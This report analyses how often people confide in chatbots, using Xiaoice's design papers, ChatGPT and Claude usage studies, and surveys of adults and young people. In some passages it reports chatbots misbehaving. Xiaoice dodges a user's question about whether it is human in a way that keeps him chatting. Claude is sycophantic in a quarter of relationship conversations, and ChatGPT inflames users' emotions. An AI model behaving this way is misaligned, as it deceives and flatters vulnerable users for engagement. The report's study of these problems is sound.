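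Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group behind Xiaoice, already gave its average as 23 in his 2015 Nautilus article *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot*, but the table lists 19 for the version launched that August. The two averages may cover different periods or users.

A minority of long sessions can also raise the average far above the length of most sessions. If 80 sessions out of 100 last 5 turns and the other 20 last 95, the CPS is 23. The developers did not publish the median, which would show how long a typical session was.

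Xiaoice's developers define "active users" as subscribed users, and their figure of 660 million counts everyone the chatbot had attracted since 2014, in five countries and on more than 40 platforms. Someone who tried it once in 2015 may still be in the total, and someone who used it on two platforms may be counted twice. The total indicates how far Xiaoice spread, but not how many people confided in it or used it in a given month.

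Distribution also contributed a lot to the growth in users. The total rose from 20 million to 660 million while Microsoft was adding countries, platforms, voice calls and smart devices. CPS stayed at 23 for the last three versions. The developers saw this as an achievement because they were adding task skills that shorten conversations, but it also means the average session did not get longer in the two years when the number of users grew most.

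They credit the empathy module with strengthening users' emotional connection to Xiaoice, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In a test on Weibo, the number of users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but CPS did not change significantly. They give no figure for a comparison group without the module, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise the module caused.

The longest conversation, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. The longest in the United States lasted almost 24 hours, and the longest in Japan lasted 17. The developers checked with the users that no second chatbot was involved. They then limited each session to 30 minutes to protect users' health, which suggests that they did not see such long conversations as a benefit.

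### What people told Xiaoice

Wang wrote that most of Xiaoice's conversations were about private matters, a much broader category than emotional ones, and that use rose sharply close to midnight. His examples include messages from a person soaked by rain and from another asking whether Xiaoice had eaten lunch. Neither message needs an answer, and Wang suggested that people sent them to Xiaoice because they did not want to bother their friends. This resembles using a chatbot for companionship, but not confiding a trouble in it.

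Other messages were plainly emotional. In a 23-minute conversation that Wang quotes, a woman says a man she likes has been ignoring her for days. Xiaoice tells her to ignore him too, and later adds that he may not be that interested. Wang presents this bluntness as part of what made Xiaoice seem human. It was careless advice to give someone who was upset, because the program had almost no information about the man.

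Zhou and colleagues, who developed Xiaoice, follow one user for about nine weeks. At first he asked what Xiaoice could do, and within two weeks he was discussing a Japanese comic with it. At four weeks he asked what kind of boys girls like, and by seven weeks he was talking to it almost every day. Two weeks later he told it that the woman he loved had turned him down. His case clearly illustrates a shift from curiosity to confiding, but the developers chose it to show that their design worked.

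Xiaoice's developers did not publish a breakdown of conversations by topic. When the system detected an extremely unhappy message, it could start a skill called "Comforting me for 33 days", which it did in more than 50 million sessions. By May 2018, Xiaoice had recorded over 30 billion exchanges. At 23 exchanges per session, that is about 1.3 billion sessions, so a very rough estimate is that the skill ran in about 4% of them.

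The true share of emotional sessions was probably higher, because the skill responded only to extreme unhappiness and may not have existed from the start. Distress probably still didn't fill most conversations, even though Xiaoice was designed for emotional connection. Much of the rest seems to have been banter, boredom, hobbies and small requests. More than four million people used Xiaoice to write poems.

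### Whether the long conversations did people good

Zhou and colleagues describe a woman who talked to Xiaoice late one night after a break-up, and conclude that it helped her regain her confidence. She called it nice and said she was glad it was there. But the only evidence is the conversation, which cannot show how she felt the next morning or whether she would have called a friend without Xiaoice. To measure a benefit, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

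Xiaoice's developers also warned that its "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted. They wrote that Xiaoice could never replace a human companion and should help users connect with other people. If someone tried to start a long conversation at two in the morning, Xiaoice could suggest going to bed.

Their published examples do not always follow these principles. They wrote that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. Yet when the man in the nine-week example asked whether Xiaoice was human, it answered that he would find out by chatting with it more. This reply could raise CPS by keeping him chatting, but it did not honestly answer his question.

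Emotional connection had commercial uses too. Rinna, the Japanese version of Xiaoice, could send users a shop's coupons when their conversations suggested they needed something. The developers report that far more people acted on these offers than on those sent through other channels. Users might welcome a discount but not expect a remark to a companion to lead to an advertisement.

### After Microsoft

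Microsoft moved Xiaoice into a separate company in July 2020. Di Li and Harry Shum, who co-wrote the design paper, went on to lead it as chief executive and chairman. Xiaoice continued as a business, while Microsoft narrowed Cortana to an office assistant and then discontinued it.

Cortana and Xiaoice had very different chances of succeeding, so Xiaoice's greater success is weak evidence that people wanted a companion more than an assistant. On phones, Cortana competed with assistants that Apple and Google had built in, and Microsoft gave up its own phone system. Xiaoice reached people inside the most popular messaging apps in China. By 2018 its technology also ran customer-service chatbots for shops, so part of its success came from practical work rather than companionship.

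Chinese companies later built companion apps on large language models, including Xingye from MiniMax and Maoxiang from ByteDance. Xiaoice had offered each country a single persona, but these apps let people choose or create characters, as Character.AI does. ByteDance also runs Doubao, a general-purpose assistant, so it now offers both a companion and an assistant, as Microsoft did in 2014. Xiaoice's figures can't be used to estimate how many Doubao users confide in it, because people use Doubao for all kinds of tasks.

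In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not design these services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent. They also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Xiaoice's 30-minute limit was stricter, but a company that judges its chatbot by conversation turns per session (CPS) would find it hard to show that dependence was never one of its goals.

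### From separate products to one chat window

In the 2010s, people had to choose between an assistant that could barely hold a conversation and a companion that could perform only the tasks its developers had prepared. The product they chose largely determined what they talked about. A large language model can write a spreadsheet formula and then respond to news of a divorce in the same window, so records from the older products cannot predict how people will divide their time between practical tasks and personal conversation. Someone who asked Alexa only for music in 2016 might have talked about much more if Alexa had been able to answer.

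Emotional use of chatbots developed alongside practical use, rather than after people had lost interest in productivity. ELIZA had a script for imitating a therapist and others for teaching within about two years, and Xiaoice grew while hundreds of millions of people were giving instructions to voice assistants. Xiaoice's developers kept adding practical skills because they thought these would strengthen users' relationship with the chatbot, which suggests that the two uses can grow together.

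## What do company records of conversations show?

OpenAI and Anthropic can sort millions of real conversations by topic, and both have published results since 2025. Their researchers found talk about feelings and relationships in only 2% to 3% of messages or conversations. People asked for advice about their own lives more often, in 6% of conversations with Claude. In November 2026, The New York Times reported an internal OpenAI estimate of 15% for ChatGPT.

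Researchers outside the companies have also found a low rate of emotional use. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, volunteers in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, about 4% of which concerned emotional support.

| Records | Dates | Size | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues (ChatGPT) | May 2024 to July 2025 | 1.58 million messages | 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection |
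| OpenAI Signals (ChatGPT) | July 2024 to September 2026 | 1 million messages a month | No separate figure for emotional messages |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Published June 2025 | 4.5 million conversations | 2.9% emotional |
| Anthropic (Claude) | March and April 2026 | 639,000 conversations | 6% seeking personal guidance |
| OpenAI's internal document (ChatGPT) | Unpublished | Unpublished | 15% seeking life advice |
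| Rutgers University (ChatGPT) | July 2025 to June 2026 | 3.4 million conversations | About 4% for emotional support |

### How often people write to ChatGPT about feelings

For their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages from about 1.1 million conversations. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The researchers' model labelled 1.9% of the messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play. Programming made up 4.2%, according to Search Engine Journal. That is only about twice the share for relationships and personal reflection, though many people consider programming a central use of AI.

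By July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI called both coding and self-expression "niche", but the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection would come to roughly 340 million a week, or about one for every two users. A minority of users probably sent most of them. OpenAI and MIT found in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional signals.

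At least for ChatGPT, these results contradict the claim that emotional use already exceeds productivity use. Even if the model classifying the messages had missed four out of every five about relationships, their true share would be under 10%.

Sounding-board use is harder to find in the data. When Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by what the user wanted, 49% were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing". Someone talking through whether to move back to his home town would mostly send "asking" messages, and so would someone checking who was president after Lincoln. The 49% therefore includes much of the sounding-board use, along with a very large number of factual questions.

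According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), asking is the largest category of use outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something.

### How OpenAI Signals sorts emotional messages

OpenAI began publishing monthly figures in February 2026 under the name OpenAI Signals. The first release covered July 2024 to December 2025 and showed a steady decline in work-related messages, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). The current version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), runs to September 2026. It uses the same sorting instructions as the 2025 study, so the months are comparable as long as the model applying those instructions has not changed.

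The monthly sample has grown from 100,000 messages in the first version to 1 million. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI also recalculated the earlier months, so the new series does not exactly match the old one. The 2025 study put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024, while version 3.0 starts at 48.4% in July 2024. Comparing figures from different versions could therefore make a change of method look like a change in behaviour.

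The published files combine the model's labels into seven topics. One topic, self-expression, contains three labels:

- Greetings and chitchat, such as "Do you like ice cream?"
- Relationships and personal reflection, such as "Im so happy about my promotion!"
- Games and role-play, such as a request that ChatGPT play a Klingon and discuss working with humans.

The self-expression category is a poor measure of emotional use because it includes messages containing only "Hola" and leaves out personal messages that the model classifies under other topics. One such message in OpenAI's samples is a request for help with a letter to the user's father.

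The label also applies only to the latest message, although the model sees the earlier ones. Suppose a woman sends ChatGPT three messages: she describes a quarrel with her sister, asks for a draft of a text to her sister, and then asks how to block a number. OpenAI's model would probably label the messages self-expression, writing and practical guidance, although all three are about the same quarrel.

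The files report only the seven topics, so people outside OpenAI can track self-expression as a whole from month to month, but not the narrower label behind the 1.9% figure. If self-expression doubled, they could not tell whether more people were discussing their marriages or greeting the chatbot.

The random noise in OpenAI's counts hardly affects the main trends. According to the documentation for the first version, OpenAI chose the amount of noise based on how much one message can change the counts. A message can affect at most 21 sets of counts, once in each, and an adjustment for the day it was sent can make it count as up to 1.5 messages. One message can therefore shift the whole collection of counts by at most √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87.

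OpenAI scales the noise to that number and to a privacy setting called epsilon. A lower epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise. With the first version's epsilon of 2, the noise would typically change a count by a few dozen messages at most, or a few hundredths of a percentage point in a sample of 100,000. Version 3.0 uses a stricter epsilon of 1 for its latest three months, but its sample is ten times as large.

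The noise matters more for small groups, such as older users in one country, and OpenAI withholds any count of 100 messages or fewer. Mislabelled messages are a bigger problem for the headline figures, because a larger sample doesn't correct them.

### Whether the emotional share has grown since 2024

Signals measures the same product in the same way over 27 months, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that the share of emotional use is growing. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files of version 3.0 and reports that people now use ChatGPT more for "chatting" than they did two years earlier. Figures for the other topics limit how large that increase can be:

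| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other, combined | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the four topics above it. It grew by almost 13 percentage points, but Rijo reports that people also look things up more, so self-expression explains only part of the rise. Self-expression is probably still a small topic. In August 2026 OpenAI put multimedia at 7.8% of messages and named three larger uses (practical guidance, writing and seeking information). Self-expression was not among them, so it was probably below 7.8%.

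Chatting's share of ChatGPT messages may have grown partly because programmers moved their requests to Codex, OpenAI's separate programming product, which Signals leaves out. That would raise every other topic's share of the remaining messages. If technical messages fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of the total this way, that alone would raise a topic that started at 4% to about 4.4%.

The users have changed as well. People with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share sent by 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share sent by people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. If these groups differ in how often they chat or confide, the overall percentage could change even if no individual changed their habits.

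Self-expression has probably grown since 2024 from a low level. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether messages about relationships and feelings have grown too.

### What happens in emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic published a study of emotional conversations in June 2025. Its model classified 131,484 of about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts, or 2.9%, as emotional. Most of these involved interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, or at most about one in six emotional ones. Anthropic counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages, because it did not consider shorter exchanges truly interactive.

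People seeking interpersonal advice were often at a turning point, such as choosing their next job or sorting out a romantic relationship. Coaching conversations ranged from job hunting to questions about existence and consciousness. People explicitly seeking company tended to have heavier concerns, including existential dread, lasting loneliness and trouble forming close relationships.

Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the user had not come for it. In the unusual conversations where the user sent at least 50 messages, people worked through psychological trauma and conflicts at work, but they also discussed AI consciousness and collaborated on creative projects, so a very long conversation is not necessarily an emotional one. Anthropic did not follow individual users, so it does not know whether those whose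 counselling turned into companionship later returned for more companionship.

Anthropic also measured how the user's mood changed within a conversation. It used a model to rate the mood expressed in each user message on five levels, from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). For conversations with at least six user messages, it compared the average of the first three with the average of the last three. For example, if the first three score −0.5, −1 and −0.5 and the last three score 0, 0 and +0.5, the average rises from about −0.67 to +0.17, an improvement of about 0.83.

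On average, people ended coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations slightly more positively than they began. This is some evidence that Claude was not usually making people's mood steadily worse. But Anthropic points out that people usually begin by describing what is wrong and then discuss it in more neutral language, so the change is weak evidence that the conversations helped. Someone who opens with "My sister won't speak to me" and ends with "OK, thanks" would be counted as more positive even if they felt no better. Without a comparison group, such as people who wrote about the same problem in a diary, the researchers cannot separate the effect of talking to Claude from the usual course of such a conversation.

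Claude refused a request or challenged something the user had said in less than 10% of these conversations, usually to protect someone from harm. It did so, for example, when users asked for dangerous weight-loss advice, mentioned self-harm, or asked for a diagnosis it could not give. Anthropic saw an advantage in Claude pushing back so rarely, since people could raise sensitive subjects without fear of judgement. It also worried that they might get used to "endless empathy", unconditional support that people rarely give one another.

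### Advice about one's own life

For its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. Using its model, Anthropic classified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as conversations in which people were seeking guidance.

The filtering prevents someone who has hundreds of conversations from counting hundreds of times, but the 6% is still not the percentage of people who ask Claude for guidance. A person who asks for guidance in one conversation out of twenty would usually appear in the sample with one of the other nineteen. The share of users who sometimes ask for guidance is therefore probably well above 6%.

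The guidance was mostly practical. Health and careers made up 53% of these conversations, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest covered personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. The relationship conversations numbered about 4,500, or 0.7% of the whole sample. This is less than the 2.9% that Anthropic classified as emotional a year earlier, but the two studies used different categories, so the difference doesn't show whether emotional use fell.

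Some questions were about serious matters, including immigration, infant care, doses of medicine and credit card debt. Some people told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. About 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The true figure could be much higher, since people have little reason to tell a chatbot who else they have consulted.

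Anthropic measured excessive agreement, which AI researchers call sycophancy, by having a model judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The rate of sycophancy was 9% overall, 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, the highest of any topic. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because far more people asked about them than about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were an eighth of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

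Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they did not. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral, especially when it has only one side of the story. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

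### The internal OpenAI estimate

An unpublished OpenAI document gives a much higher figure for ChatGPT, with people seeking life advice in about 15% of conversations. An employee shared the document with The New York Times, and Kashmir Hill reported the figure in "A.I. Is His Wingman" on 29 November 2026. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) adds that almost half of these life-advice conversations concern relationships with other people, which would be about 7% of all conversations.

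That is several times the 1.9% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified as relationships and personal reflection, though the two figures count different things. Hill's main example is a user whose requests can fall into different categories. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as a hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who runs much of his dating life through ChatGPT and Claude. He asks the chatbots to polish his dating profile, interpret messages from the women he meets and draft appeals against a ban from the dating app Hinge. A researcher could reasonably count all of this as help with relationships, but under the Signals instructions the profile and the appeals would probably count as writing.

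Other people in Hill's article use ChatGPT in ways that are just as hard to classify. A couple in their forties use it as a mediator because it slows their arguments down. A psychotherapist in Portugal uploads transcripts of sessions with clients to review her own work, so she is using it for her job even though the conversations are full of other people's feelings.

OpenAI has not released the document's sample, dates or definition of life advice. If the definition includes questions about diets and salaries, 15% would be unsurprising, since health and careers made up more than half of the guidance Anthropic found. The estimate deserves some weight because OpenAI has the best access to the data and did not produce the figure for publicity. But it is weaker evidence than the published studies until outsiders can see how OpenAI arrived at it, and it cannot show whether requests for advice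 are increasing.

The Times also reported a warning from the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour, which had reviewed the chatbot's relationship advice. The team found that ChatGPT could heighten a user's emotions, begin analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to unanswerable questions such as "Will he love me again?" Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge their assistants can worsen tensions by being too categorical. OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions respond to hard questions about relationships.

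Anthropic's 6% figure for Claude comes from the roughly 639,000 conversations of March and April 2026. Faisal's coverage of the document wrongly attributes it to a separate study of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

### Shared chats, strong attachment and time of day

A November 2025 Washington Post analysis covered about 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating a link to them, so it did not require a company's cooperation. About 10% appeared to involve users discussing their emotions with the chatbot. The sample is useful for finding examples but does not give a reliable rate, because people choose which conversations to share. Few would bother to share a request to convert ounces to grams, which would push the emotional percentage up, but few would knowingly publish their most painful conversations, which would push it down.

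In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company was looking only for attachment that seemed to come at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so someone who talks to ChatGPT about her divorce once a week would not normally count. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

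A rate as low as 0.15% is very sensitive to mistakes. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. It could also miss people who are deeply attached to ChatGPT but never say so in their messages. The figure is best read as a rough indication that strong attachment is rare among ChatGPT's users, and it does not contradict higher figures for ordinary emotional use.

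Microsoft's Copilot usage report, published in December 2025, covers 37.5 million conversations from January to September of that year. It mainly compares topic rankings across times and devices, so it gives no percentage to compare with the other figures. Health was the leading topic on phones throughout the day, while work was prominent on computers during office hours. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings late at night. The pattern suggests that a study of only one device could badly misjudge how people divide their use, even if the explanation is simply that they work at a desk and use their phones for everything else. Microsoft left out business and education accounts, so office users of its paid Copilot are missing.

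### Who is missing, and who did the counting

The published ChatGPT studies exclude anyone who gave an age under 18, and Claude is open only to adults, so these records don't show how teenagers use chatbots. Signals also leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of having their conversations used for training. Someone who writes to ChatGPT about an affair has more reason to opt out than someone who wants a recipe, so this may lower the share of emotional conversations. Leaving out business accounts and Codex raises that share, because it removes mostly practical requests.

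Anthropic's studies have a different bias. The company says that people use Claude mostly for work and that its users are not representative of the population. Its 2025 study also covered only text conversations, although OpenAI had found that emotional topics were more common in spoken ones. All of these records come from general-purpose assistants, so none includes people who confide in Replika or Character.AI instead.

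Everyone who produced these figures, except the Post and Rutgers, worked for or with the company whose product they studied. For good privacy reasons, outsiders cannot read the conversations and sort them again, so they depend on the categories the companies choose and on what the companies publish.

It isn't obvious which result OpenAI would prefer. The company sells ChatGPT to businesses, so it has reason to present it as a tool for work, and it faces lawsuits over harm to distressed users, so it has reason to play down emotional use. But Axios suggests that more personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business, and Rijo points out that people use ChatGPT least for work on the plans that carry ads.

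OpenAI's presentation of its August 2026 release went further than its data. The company described a shift "from asking to doing", but its main evidence was that people are more likely to have ChatGPT do things at work than outside work. This compares two settings in the same period and doesn't show a change over time. OpenAI also published the underlying files, which is a strength because reporters and researchers can check such claims.

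The Rutgers project offers a partial check on the companies' figures. Its researchers recruited 73,852 people, based their results on 65,689 adults among them, and used a language model to read each person's side of their conversations. They had a model check every conversation for any connection with health, including emotional support, and 22% had one. Emotional support made up 20% of those, or about 4.4% of all conversations. That is higher than the 1.9% figure for ChatGPT messages from 2025, but the Rutgers researchers counted whole conversations rather than messages, defined the category differently and covered only the United States.

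The panel has its own bias, because everyone in it agreed to let researchers see their chats, and some of the most private people will have declined. Its members were also fairly light users, averaging about 52 conversations each over the year. If 4.4% of those were about emotional support, an average member would have had two or three such conversations.

An average like that can hide large differences between people. In Rutgers University's results, health and medicine was the main subject of only 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject.

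## How many people say they confide in chatbots?

About 10% of American adults say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew Research Center survey that is the best guide to the adult population. Figures from other surveys in 2025 and 2026 range from 6% to nearly 80%. Much of that variation arises because researchers asked different groups of people and phrased the question differently.

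### American adults

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of these, 49% said they used chatbots. Pew then asked these users whether they ever used a chatbot for each purpose on a list.

| Purpose | Chatbot users | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (people with jobs only) | 63% | 38% |
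| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Employed people made up 59% of the adults surveyed, so about 22% of all adults use a chatbot for work. That is roughly twice the share who use one for emotional support. Four times as many people use chatbots to search for information as for emotional support. In the United States, emotional use is less common than practical use, both by number of people and by number of messages.

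The 10% could be somewhat too high, because a person who asked a chatbot how to handle a difficult landlord might say yes to "emotional support or advice". It could also miss people who use a chatbot as a sounding board but don't think of this as emotional. Scott Criqui, a human resources executive in the Kansas City area, might well answer no to Pew's question, for example. He told The Washington Post, in an article republished by Newsday, that he gave a chatbot a statement of his values and his personality test results, and now uses it as a "personal coach" to check big decisions.

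### What the 27% in the Elon poll includes

The same Post article reported in September 2026 that 27% of Americans bring personal, emotional or social matters to chatbots. The figure comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Post journalists helped design, and covers only adults who use the internet. Most American adults do, so the restriction makes little difference. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users from 18 to 22 May 2026, and the researchers kept a sample of 4,031 that resembled the population.

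The definition makes much more difference. Respondents counted towards the 27% if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, and one of the seven was to amuse or entertain themselves. Rainie and Husser (2026), who led the research, give the percentage of this group who chose each purpose. Multiplying by 27% gives a rough share of all internet-using adults:

| Purpose in the past six months | Share of the 27% | Internet-using adults |
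|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The rows overlap because people could choose several purposes. The figures of 9% for discussing feelings and 5% for companionship are very close to Pew's 10% and 4%. The two organisations recruited people differently, so their agreement on similar questions is a good reason to trust the results.

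The Post reported that half of these users feel better after talking to AI when they are stressed or upset. In Elon University's report, 51% agreed with a statement to that effect. These users make up 27% of internet-using adults, so those who agreed are about 14% of internet-using adults, including people who mainly use AI for fun.

Few of them seem to prefer chatbots to people. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Yet 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.

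### How the question changes the answer

In the Elon poll, researchers asked the same people about similar behaviour twice, first with a list of purposes to tick and later with statements to agree or disagree with. The form of the question made a large difference. Only 32% ticked discussing feelings or things on their mind, but 50% agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings". Only 20% ticked companionship when lonely, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". Unlike the list, the statements had no six-month limit, and people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them.

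Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, found a much larger gap in a survey of the United States and Britain. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 reported some experience with chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. But fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. Someone who tried a chatbot for companionship once, out of curiosity, could report "some experience" without feeling a bond.

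The 80% is also higher than the 66% of Americans under 30 who told Pew they used chatbots for any purpose. Pasquarelli's respondents may have been unusually keen on AI, or many may have counted a single use. Either way, the figure doesn't show what share of young adults have an AI companion.

The lower figure has more support. In November 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they had ever felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot, and 6% said yes (*Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*). Elon's agree-or-disagree version again produced a higher number, with roughly 10% of internet-using adults, or about 36% of its group, feeling emotionally connected to at least one AI tool.

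According to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% of 507 adults polled for George Mason University in early December 2025 said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so every day. That result is hard to explain, because two months later Pew found that only 49% of adults used chatbots at all. Sampling error in a poll of 507 people would rarely exceed about four percentage points, so the George Mason respondents probably differed from the public or understood the question very broadly. Pew's sample was ten times as large, and its estimate deserves much more weight.

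Careless answers can also inflate figures for rare behaviour. If 4 respondents in 100 click yes to everything to finish a survey quickly, a true rate of 4% comes out as about 8%, while one of 42% rises only to about 44%. This may partly explain why a Wheatley Institute survey found that one in seven Americans aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships chat with an AI romantic companion (Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*). That figure is about twice the 7% of all adults under 30 who told Pew they used chatbots for companionship of any kind. The institute recruited 2,431 people online and filled quotas to match the population, a method that is less effective than random selection at keeping out people who answer surveys for the reward.

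### Teenagers and other countries

Gallup published the largest survey of young people in November 2026, with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The online survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% figure doesn't measure how many confided in AI, because the advice might have been about an essay or which trainers to buy.

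About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since no more than 7% lacked one, at least 26% of the whole sample had both a strong friendship and an AI companion. That is more than three-quarters of those with an AI companion. This suggests that AI companionship is not mainly for people who have nobody else, though a person with one good friend can still be lonely.

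In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the relationship as medium in quality than as high or low, which suggests that most of these companions did not matter greatly to their users. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated theirs highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain. A survey of Americans may therefore understate how common confiding is among young people elsewhere.

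Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, reported a similar figure in September 2026. More than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). This is easy to agree with, since it can be true even of people who find most of their friends and relatives easier to confide in than the AI.

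Fewer American teenagers report emotional use when the question is narrower. Pew found that 12% of them use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, compared with 57% who search for information and 54% who get help with schoolwork (Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). In England, 39% of those aged 11 to 18 use chatbots for "support" and 21% find AI easier to talk to than a real person, according to *Gen Z’s loneliness crisis is driving many to lean on AI chatbots* (2026) by YPulse, a youth research company. YPulse attributes these figures only to "recent data", so the comparison with American teenagers is unreliable.

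The highest figure for plain confiding comes from a South Korean survey of 1,110 young jobseekers, run by the recruitment site Catch in August 2026. In it, 70% said they had told generative AI about their worries or private feelings, and 76% of those had acted on its advice. When Catch asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% said friends, 26% AI, 18% family, 13% romantic partners and 4% a professional counsellor (김 (2026), in *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*).

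The ranking is more informative than the 70% figure because respondents had to choose between AI and the alternatives. But they were jobseekers, and many probably had a specific worry that a chatbot can help with, such as a rejected application. Their answers can't be generalized to all young Koreans, let alone Koreans of all ages.

### Age, sex and frequency of use

Pew's results by age, from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), show a steep decline. Older people are less likely to use chatbots at all, so the last column divides the share who seek emotional support by the share who use chatbots:

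| Age | Use chatbots | Use them for emotional support or advice | Approximate share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 20% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 13% | 21% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 4% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 2% | 9% |

Lower use explains only part of the decline, because a chatbot user under 30 is about three times as likely to seek emotional support as a user over 50. The 30% among young users is close to the 31% of regular users in the British survey by Enock and Margetts, so many of the "one in three" results may describe people who already use chatbots a lot.

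American teenagers, however, report confiding in chatbots less than adults under 30 do. The George Mason poll found the most use among people aged 25 to 34, the group in which Pasquarelli found the most emotional bonds. Teenagers may be less willing to admit to confiding, but adults in their twenties and early thirties also have more to talk about, such as jobs, rent and break-ups.

Men and women report confiding in chatbots at similar rates. Pew found that women were slightly more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, although men used chatbots more often, and it found no difference for companionship. In the Elon poll, 30% of men and 24% of women counted as companion users, a gap that comes almost entirely from entertainment. Combining the tables of Rainie and Husser shows that about 22% of internet-using men and 14% of women used AI to entertain themselves, while 8% of men and 9%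 of women discussed their feelings with it.

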